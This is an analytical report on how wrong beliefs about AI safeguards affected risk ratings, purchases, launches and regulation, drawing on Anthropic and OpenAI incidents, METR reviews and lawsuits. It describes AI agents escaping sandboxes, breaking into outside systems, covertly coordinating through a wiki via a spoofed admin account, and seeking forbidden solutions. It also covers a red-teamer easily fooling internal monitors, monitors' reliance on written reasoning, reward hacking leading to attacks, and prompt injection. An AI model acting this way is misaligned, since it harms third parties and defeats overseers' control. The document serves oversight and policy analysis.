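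Anthropic's knowledge in February was even less complete than it realised in July. The people who wrote its "very low" rating, published in February, did not know that one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists this as the fourth such break-in, though it happened before the three the company first disclosed. Anthropic found it in August, after its first search had missed it.

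People inside the company disagreed about the change. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also disclosed the model's conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. If that description of the decision is accurate, people with much the same information about the same safeguards disagreed about the rating, so some of the difference between "very low" and "low" comes from how much weight people give to doubts about their own argument.

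Mowshowitz would have chosen "low" even if all of Anthropic's claims had seemed convincing. Mowshowitz also points out that the overall rating could not have been "very low" on the report's own terms, because the eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

A rating can also stay the same because its definition has changed, which someone comparing only the two reports' verdicts would miss. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give some attackers significant help but judges that they do not meet the new threshold.

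### METR accepts the rating but not the argument

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the argument. As outside reviewers, they had access to material that most readers did not. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

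The reviewers had read the internal version of the report. Some of the examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public evidence would therefore have a more favorable view of this safeguard than the reviewers did.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it on the report alone and did not test the monitoring themselves, so their judgment that the monitoring was weaker than it looked is an informed reading of Anthropic's own examples. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

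METR had come to a similar view of an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously before automating it completely.

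METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. METR was less critical in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but suggested further analysis in some places.

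A low risk rating based mainly on a model's limited capability can quickly become outdated, so the people giving it need to know when the model is no longer so limited. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements because the models had reached the top of the scale. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

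### Monitors at four companies

The Anthropic reviews concern one company's argument about itself, while METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part in a pilot exercise between February 16 and March 16. METR examined the risk from agents that the companies use internally, especially the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or control. The companies' redactions seem to have had little effect on the report, since they removed no information important to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise.

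As part of the exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June 2026 progress report. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

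People who hear only that a researcher beat the monitors with modest effort will probably underrate them, while METR's conclusion alone may lead people to overrate them. The monitors worked well enough because current models had to write out complicated plans where software could read them. A model that could plan the same attack without writing it out would be in a position closer to the researcher's, so the monitoring depends on Anthropic's first claim, about covert capabilities. Experts who attribute the low risk to monitoring are partly relying on the models' need to write out their plans, and they should give the monitoring less credit as that need declines.

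*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in the summer, which found several new vulnerabilities.

### What readers of public documents are likely to get wrong

Most policy specialists, buyers and security researchers can read only the public version of a risk report. Based on METR's October review, these readers could reach the right overall rating for partly the wrong reason, by attributing to the safeguards some of the safety that comes from the models' limited capabilities.

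Overestimating a safeguard does little harm while models are weak, but the same error matters more as they become more capable. Suppose only 1% of attempts at serious sabotage could succeed without monitoring, and a reader thinks monitoring stops 90% of those when it really stops 50%. The reader expects 0.1% of attempts to succeed, and the true figure is 0.5%. If later models could succeed in half of their unmonitored attempts, the reader would expect 5% of monitored attempts to succeed, and the true figure would be 25%.

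Redaction can produce this error even when the company doesn't intend to mislead. A company has good security reasons to hide exactly how a monitor fails, but much less reason to hide that the monitor exists. Collins argued that users of a technology become too certain because the builders' caveats don't reach them. Here the company removes some of the caveats on purpose, and the general description that remains sounds more reassuring than the full text. Redactions could also hide strengths, so a reader should not assume the worst about every blacked-out passage.

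Redactions were a more serious problem for METR's wider assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust. Seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

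In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, the METR investigator who studied the July incident at OpenAI, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra complains that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, so an auditor asked to verify a low rating may have nothing specific to check.

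News coverage of the documents was also selective. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with Model 2 and the misalignment rating, and The Next Web noted that most other outlets also concentrated on misalignment. An expert who followed the headlines would have learned about the rating Anthropic raised because it had become less certain, but might never have heard about the February rating it corrected because of an actual gap in its classifiers.

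### Anthropic's reasons for withholding and disclosing

In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives two reasons for redacting text. Some text could help people misuse its models, and some would reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justifies. Anthropic's technical staff, including its Stress-Testing Team, and some external reviewers can read the unredacted version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, also mentions protecting details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. Anthropic said the redactions to METR's assessment of AI research removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

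The last reason has some merit on safety grounds. If AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing exactly how one company has sped it up could make the problem worse. But withholding the passage also serves the company's commercial interest, and an outsider who can't see it can't tell which consideration was decisive.

Claude's review of the August report, which Anthropic published, objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". It also found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that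 the last two problems would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

Anthropic chose to publish much that reflects badly on it. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company believes it is important to be open about what its models do, and says it disclosed the failures in the August report partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

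There is a good argument that such disclosures are a sign of working oversight. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had earlier asked whether the document Anthropic published alongside its Claude 4 Opus model would look much the same if the company had released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that its checks were sufficient. Reassuring test results are weak evidence if a mistaken company would publish them too. A report that identifies an eleven-month gap and lowers the company's own earlier marks is stronger evidence of honesty, because a company hiding its failures would be much less likely to write it. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured for about this reason. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His reassurance assumes that the company has not left out the worst.

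A lack of disclosures from other companies should therefore not count in their favour. The Next Web observed in August that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A buyer comparing public records might rank Anthropic below a rival that has disclosed no gaps, when the rival may not have looked for any.

Anthropic has been less impressive at finding its failures than at disclosing them. An outsider's tip revealed the stolen key. Anthropic searched for break-ins in its own tests after OpenAI had announced one, and found the fourth case while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of the risk reports, but by mid-August it had not asked for one.

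## How assumed safeguards affect buying, launching and regulating AI

Anthropic's correction of its February rating shows that discovering a gap in a safeguard can change a risk assessment. It is harder to show that a false belief about a safeguard changed a decision, because investors, buyers, managers and regulators also care about price, speed and politics. For example, a manager may launch a product regardless of its risk assessment.

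### Investors who thought software was doing the work

Investors' decisions are unusually well documented because US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, have reconstructed some of them. The missing component in these cases was usually the AI itself rather than a safeguard, but the cases still show how careful buyers come to believe in a component that nobody has built.

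In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The settlements don't show how many clients chose either adviser because of its claims about AI.

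The case of Nate, a shopping app, offers much more detail about what buyers checked. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed users' purchases on any retail website. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges, and both cases were at an early stage in June 2026, so what follows is allegation.

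An employee of one venture capital fund bought something through the app, then asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites that mattered most. Within five weeks, that fund and another had each invested $4 million.

The test purchase told the fund almost nothing. Suppose the employee was 70% sure beforehand that software placed the orders. Suppose also that working software would complete a test purchase 95% of the time and a person on standby would complete it 99% of the time. After a successful purchase, the employee's confidence should be

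(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 69%,

which is slightly lower than before. The SEC alleges that Saniger did keep engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers would fill their orders promptly. Timing a few orders from an unfamiliar address would have been a better test. Saniger had told the second fund that an order took 10 seconds on average, and manual orders took much longer. A safeguard demonstration has the same weakness if the supplier chooses which dangerous command the classifier will block.

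Most of Nate's employees also didn't know how much of the work was automated. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard of automation figures and called the data a trade secret. A Nate salesperson could therefore have sincerely assured a customer that the AI worked.

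The SEC alleges that Saniger's claims about AI were important to the funds' decisions, but it has to argue this to win. Investors' behavior after a news article questioned the claims in June 2022 is somewhat better evidence. Nate could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Investors stopped funding the company once they had reason to doubt the automation, but they may have stopped because they no longer trusted Saniger, and money for start-ups was getting scarcer in 2022 anyway.

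Another case Quinn Emanuel describes is closer to a missing safeguard. Kubient sold KAI, software that was supposed to detect when programs, not people, were viewing online advertisements. When Kubient went public, it claimed in its offering documents that KAI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleges that there was "no actual data" behind the claim. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

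In the Nate and Kubient cases, the buyer held the false belief and the seller allegedly knew the truth. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence that buyers can pay because they believe in an engineering component that doesn't exist, though poor evidence that engineers deceive themselves.

### What a security certificate leaves out

Companies that buy AI products can rarely inspect a supplier's systems, so they ask for general security certificates such as SOC 2, which HubSpot and the maker of McHire both held.

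Suppose the small software firm buys its agent from a supplier with such a certificate, and an attacker hides an instruction in a customer's email. The agent reads the email and sends the customer records to the attacker, using permissions the firm granted. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a database, so every control the auditor examined may have worked. The certificate is accurate, but the manager was wrong to treat it as evidence that the agent would resist hidden instructions.

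*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar, hypothetical failure. A company's security team is satisfied with an AI assistant because the supplier has the right certificates and the team's own test questions revealed no problems. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal all of its hidden instructions in casual conversation.

Purchasing forms make this mistake easy. If a form has one line for "independent security certification", a "yes" seems to cover the whole product. A certificate with AI in its title can be even more reassuring. ISO 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies and division of responsibilities. An organisation can meet it without an auditor testing whether its agents can be tricked.

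A certificate is still some evidence that a supplier tested its agent, since suppliers organised enough to pass an audit are probably more likely than average to have done so. It is also unclear how often buyers choose a product because of the misreading. Singh's example is hypothetical. McDonald's franchisees recruited through McHire while its maker held two respected certificates, but they may have chosen it because it was quick, and might have done so without any certificate.

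### How companies run their own models

Outsiders often judge a new model by the safety tests its developer publishes. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in Washington on September 29 that these tests may not represent how the developer itself uses the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Developers use a model internally before anyone outside sees it. At that stage, Chan said, it may not have gone through much safety testing and "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A policy expert who applies the published results to this period is assuming protections that may not be in place.

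Chan said that the published tests "maybe" had not been representative, and that running models with their cybersecurity safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, though he did not name any. OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged that safeguards were off in the tests that went wrong in the summer.

A small amount of less protected use can account for much of the risk. Suppose a developer's published tests show that its safeguards let through 0.1% of dangerous actions. Inside the company, a tenth of the work runs with one safeguard off, and 1% of dangerous actions get through there. The overall share is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, and more than half of the dangerous actions that get through come from that tenth.

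Internal use can also affect customers directly. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026). The data included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT without opting out of model training. A business that had carefully checked the safeguards on ChatGPT itself would probably not have considered that data could get out through OpenAI's internal systems.

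People who switch off a safeguard generally know it is off. Chan's argument is therefore mostly about companies knowingly going without safeguards that outsiders wrongly believe are in place. The best evidence that a false belief changed a decision inside a company is still Anthropic's choice to run its tests without classifiers, which made sense only if the tests were isolated.

The evidence is weaker for commercial launches. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and released it in September. Its managers therefore knew the model was dangerous without safeguards and must have been relying on those in the released version. They may have been right to do so. Safeguards on public products do sometimes fail. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government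 Accountability Office got past those on four major AI platforms. But a failure after launch doesn't establish that the managers would have delayed the release if they had expected it.

### What companies must show regulators

Regulators could require companies to prove that their safeguards work, but the main laws on advanced AI rely heavily on companies' own descriptions.

| Rules | What a company must provide | What it can decide for itself |
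|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of its risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | What the framework promises, and whether outsiders test anything |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A report to regulators on each high-risk model, with test results and, in most cases, an independent evaluation | Whether to sign the code, and what level of risk is acceptable |

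SB 53 also prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly and reasonably believes a missing safeguard is working can therefore say so without breaking this rule, though a court might decide that the belief was unreasonable if nobody had checked it.

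A company must also follow the framework it publishes. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI did not follow its own. The framework, published in May, commits OpenAI to rating each new model's risk from tier one to tier three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", said the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, but he argues that OpenAI must then follow them. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

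OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal system, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the framework doesn't assess loss of control. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already rejected a watchdog's claim that it broke the same law in February.

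An official who knew about OpenAI's May framework could easily assume that somebody had rated Astra for loss of control before its release. OpenAI may have done so privately, but it published no rating. Anyone can spot the missing rating by comparing two public documents, which isn't true of a hole in a sandbox. Nothing in the complaint suggests that an official made this assumption or would have acted differently without it.

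Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither is law. Prior approval alone would not correct a false belief, because a regulator who reads that a test environment is isolated may believe it, as Anthropic did. An evaluator inside the company could check this by trying to reach the internet from that environment, if the law gave evaluators access and they had the skill.

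### Investigations and lawsuits over safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Whether or not the companies' promises reassured the FTC, it did not drop the inquiry, which it had opened that summer.

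Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported in October that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is more than 50 pages long and contains questions about security incidents and safeguarding practices, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also wants the companies' marketing materials, and it plans to make executives testify. Neither company replied immediately when CBS News first asked about the investigation.

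A company can break the FTC's rules on deception without lying because, as Brinsa explains, it needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Telling a model in a prompt that it has no internet access is not advertising, but telling a business customer that agents run in "contained environments" might be. If the containment then fails, having sincerely believed the claim may be a weak defence unless the company had checked it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must show that the harm is substantial, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

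California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on OpenAI's commitments before suing the company. In 2025 he was among the officials who cleared its corporate restructuring, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Of these cases, this one comes closest to a regulator approving something because of a promised safeguard. But Bonta may have had other reasons to clear the restructuring, and a binding agreement can signal distrust as much as trust. The committee may also have existed but done its job badly, in which case he misjudged its effectiveness.

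California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its sandboxes and monitoring. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as the foreseeable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

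OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). On the day of the suit, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Neither response establishes what OpenAI's managers believed in July.

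The complaint is not entirely clear on this either, because it alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta can sue whichever is true, but the two support opposite explanations of the attack. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI saw them and accepted the risk, but if it missed them, it may still have thought the sandbox was holding.

Other plaintiffs also mostly allege that companies knew of the danger. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, accuses it of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California unfair competition law that Bonta is using (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for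 Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Plaintiffs have good reason to allege knowledge, because a company that saw the danger looks worse than one that was mistaken. The number of such suits is therefore weak evidence of how common honest mistakes are.

### Competition and cost without a false belief

Bonta's accusation about growth points to the strongest objection to the idea that false beliefs drive these decisions. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival may launch too early even if everyone involved knows which safeguards are missing. Checks also take time and money. Uber, for example, halved the number of operators in each test car partly so that it could run more cars.

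A false belief about safeguards can lead a manager to undervalue a safety check. Suppose a firm could spend a month checking its safeguards before a launch, and the check would halve the chance of an accident that would cost the firm $1 billion. With the classifier off, the true chance of the accident is 2%, so the check would lower it by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million. A manager who thinks the classifier is on puts the chance at 0.2% and the value of the check at $1 million.

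If a month's delay would cost $50 million in lost sales, the firm should skip the check on purely financial grounds whether or not the manager knows the truth. The false belief changes nothing. If the delay would cost $5 million, a manager who knew the truth would wait and the mistaken one would launch. The belief matters only when the cost of delay is between $1 million and $10 million, and fierce competition can push the cost above that range. (People outside the firm may bear much of the harm from an accident, which makes skipping the check attractive to the firm even more often.)

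Competition can also cause false beliefs. A team racing a rival has less time to test its sandbox, and its members have a reason not to look too hard for problems that would delay them. In that case, both explanations apply.

The main evidence that beliefs matter despite competition is that Anthropic halted work in July, and OpenAI in September, once they learned of a gap. Rivals were still working, so the pauses presumably put both companies at a disadvantage. But by then both were also under heavy public scrutiny, so continuing would have hurt them more than it would have in the spring.

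Some of the documents that regulators are now demanding could help distinguish between the explanations. A launch memo from before an accident that lists a missing safeguard as working would be good evidence of a false belief. The evidence would be stronger if the memo gave the safeguard as a reason to proceed. An email in which someone admits that the safeguard is off but insists on the release date would point to competition. In the Nate case, the SEC has similar evidence about Saniger, a staff message sent to him in June 2021 that described the automation rate as "essentially zero".

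Comparing several launches by the same company would also help. If managers fix known gaps except when a rival is about to release a model, competition is probably the better explanation. False beliefs are probably the better explanation if known gaps nearly always delay a launch and no manager had heard of the gaps that reach the public.

Because the FTC has asked for both safeguarding records and marketing materials, it could compare what engineers wrote about a sandbox with what the company told customers that week. A difference could mean that the company was lying or that the engineers' doubts never reached the marketing team. The distribution lists on the engineers' reports would help determine which. Before showing witnesses the logs, investigators could also ask them which safeguards they thought were running. They could question engineers and managers separately.

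Testimony after an accident needs to be read with the usual caution, and SB 53's good-faith exemption gives a company an extra reason to say it was honestly mistaken. Pleading ignorance helps less in an FTC deception case, because the company would still have to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims.

Getting the documents may be the hardest part. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, the company that caused the harm also held the main evidence of it. On August 4, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Unlike the subpostmasters convicted on Horizon's evidence, the attorneys general can issue subpoenas. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI has so far answered California's mostly with public information,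 blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, none of which would show what its engineers and managers told each other before July.

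## What corrects a false belief about safeguards

Courts may take years to establish what OpenAI's managers believed in July. That same month, two days after a competitor announced a security failure, Anthropic learned that one of its beliefs was false.

### Another company's disclosure

Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's July 21 announcement (OpenAI, 2026) prompted the search that exposed the open internet connection in Anthropic's own tests. Hugging Face's earlier announcement of an intrusion had probably helped OpenAI too, because it was already public when OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among its agents' files.

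The two companies' failures had little in common technically. OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws in a package service, while Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that should have been closed. An engineer who read OpenAI's announcement only for the flaws might have checked for them, found nothing and stopped. Anthropic instead searched for any sign that a supposedly offline model had reached the internet, though its first search missed the January break-in. Incident reports would help other companies more if they described both what went wrong and what to search for in the logs.

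Outsiders can't tell how often such sharing happens, because they can't count the incidents that companies keep to themselves. OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general that there were more than 80 losses of control during testing, which suggests that prompt announcements are the exception. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. One agent imitated the site's administrator by replacing a letter in the username with an almost identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about the takeover months before the public did.

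A company also can't warn others about a failure it hasn't understood. If OpenAI had understood and announced what one of its teams noticed in late May, Anthropic could have begun its search about eight weeks earlier. The new state reporting laws may speed up disclosure, but the reports go to officials, who would still have to warn other developers.

### Testing the safeguard directly

After July, both companies began checking more of their safeguards themselves. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows internally. By default, the test machine may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation.

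This check would almost certainly have caught the open connection, because a tester would only have had to try loading a web page. It is less reliable against a route the tester hasn't thought of. On July 6, OpenAI's repaired package service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents were back on the internet less than two days later.

Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox after studying its configuration. Testers tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise it closely and run the test without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

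Rare escapes take a lot of testing to find. If one run in 10,000 would find a way out, a hundred trial runs would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰), and a tester would need roughly 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance. A short trial with no escapes is therefore good evidence that escape isn't easy, but weak evidence that a large group of agents couldn't find a way out.

Two of the other practices limit the damage if the tester is wrong. Testers should confirm that a task is solvable, since models given impossible tasks tend to look for forbidden solutions. They should also write boundaries as instructions. If the sandbox leaks, as it did in Anthropic's tests, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

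OpenAI has made similar changes to its infrastructure. It says it has built controls so that taking over one service should not be enough to reach the internet, and it is investing in models that continually test its isolation. Engineers can now find some gaps that nobody suspected. But both companies run these checks on themselves, and a manager in a hurry can skip a check unless another person has to confirm it.

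### Monitoring that can stop a run

Anthropic also built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built a modified version for training, to avoid teaching models to evade the classifier.

Anthropic is also building controls that prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These could help even if nobody's beliefs change, because an employee who assumes that the safeguards are on will more often be right.

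When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The rule covers all tool use by OpenAI's stronger Astra models. SecurityWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is enough that managers might be tempted to make exceptions. The monitoring also depends on the model writing down what it is really doing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to make hidden intentions less likely.

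According to Fortune, the monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Responders must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents could therefore keep running for an hour after detection. The Decoder reports that the agents took about 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. The one-hour limit would have ended that attack early but would not necessarily have prevented a first break-in.

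The new rule mainly helps when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. It would have required the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 to show that the alert was false, and the evidence they had suggested it was real.

Suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts in a month, of which two are real. In 30 minutes, responders can rule out 80% of the false alarms and confirm half of the real problems. If they stop a run only after confirming a problem, they stop one of the two dangerous runs. If they stop every run they can't clear, they stop both, along with about 20 harmless ones. Those extra stops interrupt research, so the company needs to decide in advance who can order a pause and who can approve a restart. OpenAI says it is making those responsibilities clearer.

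The example assumes that responders never clear a real problem by mistake. Anthropic's reviewers made that mistake, though with warnings about training tasks rather than sandbox alarms. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that dismissing a warning can matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that let it cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model did not misbehave as much before this training. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

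Automatic shutdown avoids the delay of waiting for a person, but people can wrongly assume it is working, as they can with other safeguards. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during the September escape.

### What outside investigators were allowed to see

People who share a false belief are unlikely to look for evidence against it, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders. METR's 2026 reviews show how much the companies' terms differed.

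| Report published | Subject | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| May | Internal agents at four companies | Could redact its information or leave the exercise, but not block the report |
| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Had to approve the text |
| August | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Could redact anything not already public |
| October | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Could veto or redact the review |
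| November | AI-driven research at Anthropic | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

In the pilot behind the May report, a company could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR names four participants, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing its results. METR says it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It wanted to maintain working relationships with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

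For the June evaluation, METR (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had far more data, but only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although the agents' activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would, so the researchers could not test whether the company was now right about its own protections.

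OpenAI originally planned a two-day investigation and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, it provided a much fuller set of 1,196. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote the investigator Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" as a result. Without the extra visits, the investigation would probably have given readers a less accurate account.

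The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. They could not experiment on the internal model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it summarised a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no specific sign that Sol had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

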